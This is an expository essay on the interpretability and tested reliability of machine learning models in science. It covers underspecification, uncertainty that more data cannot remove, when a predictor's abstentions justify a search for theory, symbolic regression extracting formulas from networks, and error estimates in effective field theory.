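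Rudin suggests that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an equally accurate readable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version, in which the deployer must prove that no readable model has similar accuracy. The ECG network did much better than the readable measurements of slurring, so Rudin's original rule would let a hospital use it until somebody found a readable model that matched it. The stricter rule would probably never allow it, since nobody can test every possible readable model.

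Rudin agrees that deep learning has large advantages on images, although she thinks developers can make even image models partly readable. Weather maps and ECG traces are more like images than like a list of past offences, so her evidence about accuracy applies less directly to them.

### Partial transparency and missing evidence

Creel argues that scientists can often get the transparency they need without understanding everything about a system. She distinguishes three kinds:

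- functional transparency is knowledge of the rules that turn inputs into outputs;
- structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules;
- run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and data involved.

Different kinds of transparency serve different purposes. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis needs functional transparency, such as a list of the symptoms that influenced it most. An astronomer needs run transparency to discover that cosmic rays have corrupted the data in a balloon-borne telescope.

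Creel also describes Google researchers who made a network generate pictures of dumbbells. Many of the pictures included arms, so the researchers suspected that the network had rarely or never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it. Testing the network on similar photographs would not have revealed this, and the researchers did not have to interpret the network's individual weights to find it.

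Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with the help of a network is a lack of evidence connecting the two, which she calls link uncertainty. If heart scans confirmed that scarring causes the slurred downstroke in the ECGs, doctors would understand sudden death better, though the network's weights would remain just as unreadable.

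Critics reply that this is true only for a weak sense of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon with a network requires understanding the network too. The ECG example partly supports them, because the researchers had to find out that the network responded to slurring before they could look for its cause. Sullivan herself argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that models need both more external validation and more transparency when the stakes are higher.

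Debate continues over what kind of model a network is. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan compares networks to highly idealised toy models, which can show how a phenomenon might arise. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) compares them to phenomenological models, which describe regularities without giving a mechanism. For example, a table fitted to past tides can predict the next high tide in the same harbour, but it gives no reason to expect the same times in another.

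### The argument from relevant likeness

The tide table illustrates a general argument against relying on test records alone:

1. A test record supports a new prediction only if the new case is relevantly like the tested ones.
2. Every new case resembles the old ones in some ways and differs in others, so judging relevant likeness takes knowledge of which differences matter.
3. Relying on a test record therefore takes some understanding.

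Durán and Formanek accept the need for similarity when they say that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, other things being equal. Adaptive conformal prediction does not need this similarity, but its guarantee applies only to the long-run average and so does not support any particular prediction.

A researcher can sometimes judge whether new cases are like the test cases without knowing which features matter. If both sets are random draws from one population, they are alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of. The researcher then needs to know how the cases were chosen, but not what causes the outcome.

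The same reasoning applies to whole hospitals. Suppose a network has been tested in 20 hospitals, and a 21st is exchangeable with them. If there are no ties, the chance that the network does worse in the 21st than in any of the others is 1 in 21, or about 5%. But hospitals that adopt a network are rarely a random sample, and if the 21st has a new type of scanner, somebody has to judge whether the scanner affects the network's performance.

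Statistical tests are not always enough to make that judgement. In Lee's supply-chain study, they flagged even a model that still worked well. Knowledge of the subject can help more, as when a toxicologist recognises an activity cliff without inspecting the toxicity model.

A defender of tested reliability can accept the conclusion if it requires only knowledge of which factors affect the phenomenon. It is harder to say whether that knowledge also shows which factors affect the network's predictions.

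### Equal test scores and different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) report experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* suggesting that tested reliability does not stand in for understanding. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Such models may still behave very differently elsewhere.

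In one experiment, researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random numbers that started the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two networks with nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. Knowledge of retinas and cameras, however complete, would not be enough for an ophthalmologist to know which network to trust.

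The team also trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between networks. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs poorly predicted which networks were most accurate on the pixelated ones.

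Underspecification differs from misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training data, so the most accurate networks would all tend to use them. With underspecification, some networks may be fine, but researchers cannot identify them with the ordinary test.

Comparing several networks can reveal part of the problem. Pairs of the 50 networks disagreed about 25% of ordinary photographs and 51% of photographs showing the same kinds of objects in unusual settings. But networks can also agree on a wrong answer, as they did in the carbon simulations.

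Users therefore need to know something about the particular network as well as the subject, though they may be able to learn it without examining the network's weights. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model under chosen conditions. A hospital could test each network on photographs from its own camera, but only if someone realized the camera might be a problem.

Partial transparency can suggest what to test. Rudin describes an X-ray network that was responding to the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine. Knowing about lungs would not have led anyone to test for that.

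### Readable models with untested assumptions

Readable models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores that predict pressure inside the eye. Each is a simple weighted sum of gene variants. People tend to inherit certain variants together, so one can stand in for another, and the scores used different ones. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in UK Biobank, but their accuracy varied much more for non-British participants. A score's accuracy in one group was only weakly related to its accuracy in the other (rank correlation 0.135). A reader can see every variant and weight in a score and still not know whether it will work in another population.

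A standard model of epidemics has the same weakness, but reading it helps more. Let β be the rate at which an infected person transmits the disease, and D the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

Case counts from the start of an epidemic reveal this difference but not β or D separately. Two pairs of values can therefore fit the early data equally well and lead to very different epidemics:

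| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth rate (per day) | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 5% |

Someone who reads the formula can see that the case counts don't determine D, and that measuring how long patients stay infectious would. A network trained on the same case counts might forecast equally well or badly, but an epidemiologist would not learn from its weights what to measure next.

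Whether a medical predictor must be readable may depend on who acts on its predictions. Blackman (2025) reviews arguments for and against requiring explanations and finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. A doctor who reviews each prediction may notice that a patient is unusual in a way that matters, but she is less likely to notice a difference between cameras that affects only the network.

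## When a refusal to answer should lead to a search for a legible theory

When an opaque predictor abstains, its user has no readable formula to help decide what to measure next. The main options are to accept the uncertainty, collect more data of the same kind, use an existing fallback, or look for a legible theory. The right choice depends on why the predictor abstained.

| Why the predictor abstains | Example | Response |
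|---|---|---|
| The outcome is random | The toss of a fair coin | Report the probability and accept it |
| The training data contain too few similar cases | A rare family of molecules that a laboratory can easily measure | Collect more data |
| The model is unreliable here, but an established method works | An unusual arrangement of atoms, whose energy DFT can calculate | Use the fallback |
| The data leave the answer open, and no available measurement or method can settle it | The effect of a drug at a dose nobody can safely test | Look for a theory |

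### Ignorance that more of the same data cannot remove

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that more data of the same kind cannot always remove ignorance. In one example, a hidden switch has two equally likely settings. Under ordinary conditions, every outcome is a fair coin toss, whatever the setting. Under unusual conditions, the outcome is always 1 with one setting and always 0 with the other. A million observations under ordinary conditions leave the forecast for unusual conditions at 50%, but a single observation under unusual conditions reveals the setting.

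Young splits ignorance into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only a different source of data can remove. A theory cannot create the missing information either, but it can connect the unusual conditions to others that people can observe. It is therefore most valuable when nobody can make the decisive observation directly.

An ensemble can make this kind of ignorance look like noise. In a second version of the example, the true probability under unusual conditions is either 10% or 90%, depending on the switch. Young trained ensembles of eight networks on many such problems. The best single forecast is still 50%, so with enough training every network gives roughly that forecast. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, although the correct measure of ignorance was 0.368 throughout. The 50% forecast also passes calibration tests, because each setting of the switch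 occurs in half the problems. A user would probably conclude that the outcome is random and accept it.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe another way to mistake ignorance for noise. Some networks predict both a value and the amount of noise around it, and they learn the noise from the size of their own errors. The result is approximately

reported noise variance = true noise variance + (systematic error)²

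If the true noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the network's predictions are 3 too high, it outputs a standard deviation of about 3.2. In one test, an ensemble estimated substantial noise and little model uncertainty in a region where the data contained almost no noise but the networks had all failed to follow the same rapidly changing curve.

A laboratory can check for this by measuring the same sample several times. If the repeats agree closely but the network predicts a lot of noise, the cause is probably an error in the model or a variable missing from its inputs.

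Whether to search for a theory also depends on the decision at stake. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defines uncertainty as the loss a person expects even after choosing the best available action. This implies that removing ignorance is worthwhile only if it might change what somebody does. If a user needs 90% confidence to act, and noise would keep even a perfect theory below 70%, the theory would not remove any refusals.

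### Six signs that a theory is needed

Six signs suggest that a theory is worth seeking. Some have experimental support and others are inferences, so they are not an established checklist.

1. The refusals fall mostly in one region that people can describe.
2. New data from that region do not reduce them.
3. Models that are equally accurate elsewhere give different answers there.
4. The user needs to predict the effect of an intervention.
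5. The decision is irreversible, and no outcome will arrive in time to correct it.
6. Audits find confident errors on cases that the predictor should have refused.

When refusals cluster, a shared cause is plausible, and a single theory might remove many of them at once. For example, if one family of molecules accounts for 5% of queries and 60% of refusals, its refusal rate is 12 times the average. But anyone who groups refusals in hundreds of ways will find some clusters by chance, so the pattern should also hold in later refusals. Even a real cluster may only mean that the training data contained few molecules of that kind.

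Whether refusals persist as data accumulate distinguishes these explanations. If the predictor refuses 40% of queries in the region after 100 new measurements, 39% after 200 and 40% after 400, more data of this kind are apparently not helping. In Young's formal test, a significant fall in ignorance as data accumulate shows that the data can help, which makes a theory less urgent. Level ignorance doesn't show that the data can't help, because the predictor may just be learning slowly. The test also requires an accurate measure of ignorance, which Young could calculate only for artificial problems. Before starting a theory project, a laboratory should rule out noise with repeat measurements and try a different model or an additional input.

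When models diverge, the data do not determine the answer. The formulas sin x and x − x³/6 differ by only 0.0003 at x = 0.5, but at x = 3 they give 0.14 and −1.5. A researcher with measurements only up to 0.5 could not choose between them. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from an ordinary change in conditions. If all the models get worse by a similar amount in a stress test, the conditions have probably changed in a way that hurts them all. If arbitrary choices such as the random seed determine which models fail, the training data were not enough to settle the answer.

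Disagreement between equations can improve uncertainty estimates. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026) describes a program that keeps several equations that fit the data and widens its conformal intervals where the equations disagree. On 109 test problems, this raised a score for reaching the intended coverage outside the range of the data from 0.58 to 0.83 in one setting and from 0.53 to 0.92 in another. Coverage within the range stayed close to its target.

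Disagreement between networks is harder to interpret. For a simple linear model, Young proves that an ensemble's variance is proportional to the square of the scale of its random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the variance even though the data have not changed. A user should therefore check whether the disagreement persists across different designs and training settings.

Interventions can break the patterns that a predictor relies on. Newton's laws predict that if the sun suddenly lost half its mass, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving just fast enough to escape. A model that had only learned to continue past orbits would predict that the planet stays on its circle. The pneumonia network that rated patients with asthma as low-risk had a similar problem. But a randomised trial can measure the effect of an intervention without a theory to explain it, so the case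 for a theory is strongest when a trial is impossible or there are too many possible interventions to try.

**Irreversible decisions** remove the chance to learn from mistakes. Adaptive conformal prediction, for example, can correct itself only after outcomes arrive. A theory may have other consequences that people can test sooner, giving them indirect evidence about the decision. This is also an inference. But if the decision is due in one year and the research would take five, people can only delay or act cautiously.

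Confident errors do not appear in a count of refusals, so someone has to audit a random sample of the answers that the predictor released. If 1% of these are badly wrong, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. Even a calibrated predictor makes some errors, so the warning sign is more errors than the stated probabilities imply, especially if they share a cause. Even then, more varied training data may fix the problem without a theory. The networks that wrongly predicted that hurricanes would weaken did much better when their training data included strong storms from another ocean.

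### When a theory project pays for itself

An invented example shows how the costs compare. A predictor refuses 800 queries a year, and a laboratory can settle each one by measurement for $100, or $80,000 a year in total. A theory project would cost $200,000 and have a 30% chance of removing 90% of the refusals. Success would save $72,000 a year, so the expected saving is

0.3 × 0.9 × 800 × $100 = $21,600 a year

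On average, the project would take more than nine years to recover its cost, even if the theory were available immediately. That average combines success, which would recover the cost in less than three years, with failure, which would recover nothing.

Changing one assumption at a time can change the conclusion.

| Assumption | Expected saving in the first year | Years to recover the expected cost |
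|---|---|---|
| Original example | $21,600 | 9.3 |
| A successful theory also prevents confident errors costing $50,000 a year | $36,600 | 5.5 |
| The first $20,000 of work reveals whether the project will succeed | $21,600 | 3.4 |
| Refusals fall by 20% a year without a theory | $21,600 | Never |

In the third case, the laboratory stops after spending $20,000 if the early results are bad, so the expected cost of the project falls to $74,000. In the last case, the measurements that settle refusals also improve the predictor, so refusals become less frequent. The expected savings therefore shrink each year and add up to only $108,000, however long the laboratory waits.

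The least certain number is the 30% chance of success. Programs can search for formulas, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the formula. It cites benchmark comparisons in which such programs missed a substantial fraction of known equations. When the equation is unknown, nobody can be sure in advance that it has a short form.

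### Formulas extracted from networks

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits data. A typical program combines and alters candidate formulas, keeping those that are accurate and short. It works poorly with many variables, so in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network first.

The researchers used a graph network, which represents objects as points. One part of the network computes a "message" between each pair of objects, and another adds up the messages and predicts what happens to each object. The researchers trained the network to use as few numbers per message as possible, then fitted a formula to each part separately. If each part has a billion candidate formulas, fitting them separately means searching two billion formulas instead of 10¹⁸ combinations. They then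 joined the formulas and refitted the constants to the original data.

On simulated particles, this recovered several known force laws, though Cranmer and colleagues note that it did not always succeed. They then applied it to a problem without a known formula. Dark matter collects in clumps called halos, and they wanted to predict δ, the excess density of matter around each halo, from the halo and its neighbours. The method produced

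δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

where M is the halo's mass, the C's are constants, and e is a sum over neighbouring halos in which heavier and closer ones count for more. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

The researchers tested the method on unfamiliar cases by removing the densest 20% of halos from the training data and repeating the whole process. The method produced a formula of the same form.

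| | Average error on training halos | Average error on the densest halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula's error was 28% larger than the network's on familiar halos and 37% smaller on unfamiliar ones. The network is therefore the better choice for a user interested only in familiar halos. The result comes from one simulation and one kind of shift, and it doesn't measure the quality of stated uncertainties.

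Later work has produced similar successes. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization* (2023) presents an equation for cloud cover with only 11 adjustable numbers. It performed about as well as neural networks. After fine-tuning on ERA5 weather data, it transferred to new data better than the other schemes tested. In *SymTorch*, Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) extracted equations for the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, from a neural network. The equations predicted the system's behaviour better than the network did.

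### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

An accurate network may not contain a theory that anyone can extract. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planetary positions in new systems.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Symbolic regression on the network's predictions gave a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was

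F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. When a model received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time. The failure therefore came from what the transformer had learned, not from the search for a formula.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that part of the reason was how much of the past the network was given. They trained transformers on simulated orbits and looked for physical quantities in the networks' internal signals. A network given only the two most recent positions represented the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match). One given 100 positions represented the force less well, at about 0.9, but encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. It had learned to continue a curve, as Kepler did, and its predictions were more accurate than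 those of the first, Newtonian network.

Choosing a predictor by accuracy would therefore have favored the one further from Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with the right mechanism would do better in radically new situations, but they describe this as speculation. Every orbit in their data had the same gravitational strength, so the networks could not have learned how the force depends on the sun's mass. The researchers found the force only because they already knew to look for it.

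Extracting a law from a network trained on orbits has worked when people built more of the theory into the network. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a graph network trained on 30 years of data about the sun, planets and large moons. Symbolic regression on the forces it learned produced Newton's law of gravitation. The network had a separate component for the force between each pair of bodies, and Vafa and colleagues point out that its design also included Newton's laws of motion.

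### Two parameters instead of 13,451

Sometimes a simple model is available without having to be extracted from an opaque one. The aftershock network that Duede cites as a source of scientific insight has 13,451 parameters. Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, matched its ranking score of 0.85 with a two-parameter model that uses a single measure of stress. They add that members of the team that published the network had already reached about 0.85 with such stress measures in 2017, before the network was published.

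Mignan and Broccardo then replaced stress, which scientists have to estimate from uncertain assumptions, with two more direct quantities. These are the distance r from the earthquake's rupture and the average slip d along it, both in metres. The model is

log-odds of aftershocks = 10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

and it scored 0.86. Anyone can read its consequences. Doubling the distance roughly halves the odds of aftershocks, and doubling the slip raises them by about 40%.

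The model was readable but poorly calibrated. Only 5.4% of the places it gave at least a 50% chance of aftershocks had any. This is probably because the training data contained equal numbers of places with and without aftershocks, although most places have none. The formula describes a statistical pattern rather than a mechanism, so it does not explain why slip matters. Still, such a model is quick to fit, so it makes sense to try one before paying for a large network or a theory project.

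### Theories that estimate where they will fail

Some physical theories come with an estimate of their own errors. An effective field theory describes what happens at low energies while leaving out details that matter only at higher ones. Its predictions take the form

X = X₀ (c₀ + c₁Q + c₂Q² + c₃Q³ + …)

where X₀ is the typical size of the quantity and Q is the momentum of the particles divided by the theory's breakdown scale. The coefficients c are usually around 1. If Q is small, each term is much smaller than the one before it, and a physicist who stops after Q² makes an error of roughly Q³.

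Furnstahl, Klco and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying truncation errors in effective field theory*, turned this rule into probabilities by treating the omitted coefficients as random numbers of about the same size as the known ones. If the largest known coefficient is 1 and the calculation stops after Q², their ranges for the error, as a percentage of X₀, are as follows.

| Momentum divided by breakdown scale | 68% range | 95% range |
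|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | ±0.7% | ±1.4% |
| 0.33 | ±3.3% | ±6.1% |
| 0.50 | ±11% | ±21% |

These uncertainty ranges widen as the momentum approaches the breakdown scale, even where nobody has taken measurements. A neural network's uncertainty can instead shrink far from its training data, as it did for compressed carbon crystals.

The estimate depends on knowing the breakdown scale. If the true scale is half the assumed one, Q is twice as large and an error proportional to Q³ is eight times as large. Physicists can check the assumed scale by looking at the coefficients, which systematically grow or shrink from one term to the next if the scale is badly chosen.

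*Quantifying the breakdown scale of pionless effective field theory* (Ekström and Platter, 2024) used this idea to infer the breakdown scale. The theory describes collisions between neutrons and protons but leaves out pions, which carry the longest-range part of the force between those particles. Physicists therefore expect it to fail at momenta around the pion's mass. Ekström and Platter compared successive approximations at three energies and estimated that the theory breaks down at 1.4 times the pion mass, with a 68% interval from 0.96 to 1.69. Under other reasonable assumptions, the central estimate ranged from 1.0 to 1.5.

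They also checked coverage at 15 energies. The error ranges of one approximation contained the next approximation about as often as they should, allowing for chance. This tests the theory's consistency with itself, not its agreement with nature, though the better approximation also agreed well with experiments up to about 70% of the pion mass.

Few sciences can use this method, because it requires a clear gap between the scales that a theory includes and those it omits, and a reason to expect coefficients of similar size. Toxicology has nothing comparable, since replacing one group of atoms can introduce a new mechanism.

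### Formulas that fit the data and fail outside it

A readable formula can extrapolate as badly as a network. *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) tested networks trained to propose formulas and found that accuracy dropped significantly outside the range of the data. Many of the formulas fit the data without capturing the true relationship. *ERBench* (2026) recommends testing programs that propose formulas on data from outside the training range, but warns that even this may not be enough to distinguish between rival formulas.

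*TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) reports a similar failure with formulas extracted from a network that analyses quantum experiments. In one task, none of the candidate formulas was simple, accurate on familiar data and reliable on unfamiliar data. The test compared the formulas with the network's output, not with the truth, so it shows that they copied the network poorly but not that they were further from the truth. In Cranmer and colleagues' test, by contrast, the formula was more accurate because it disagreed with the network on dense halos.

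Some fields may have no compact law to find. Toxicity, for instance, arises through many separate mechanisms. If the 720 removable refusals in the cost example came equally from 20 mechanisms, a theory of one mechanism would remove only 36. At the same 30% chance of success, the search for that theory could cost at most $10,000 and still pay for itself as quickly as the original project. A known law also doesn't guarantee better predictions. Meteorologists have the equations of the atmosphere, yet AI ensembles gave better probabilities for record heat in 2022.

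A more modest goal is a readable rule for when to refuse. When the task was only to classify phases of matter, the TetrisCNN paper fitted a simple polynomial to the boundary between the network's answers instead of trying to reproduce its full output. The polynomial classified every unfamiliar test case correctly. A laboratory might similarly look for a formula that separates a predictor's reliable answers from its errors, without explaining the phenomenon. To test that formula, the laboratory would still need measured outcomes on both sides of the boundary.
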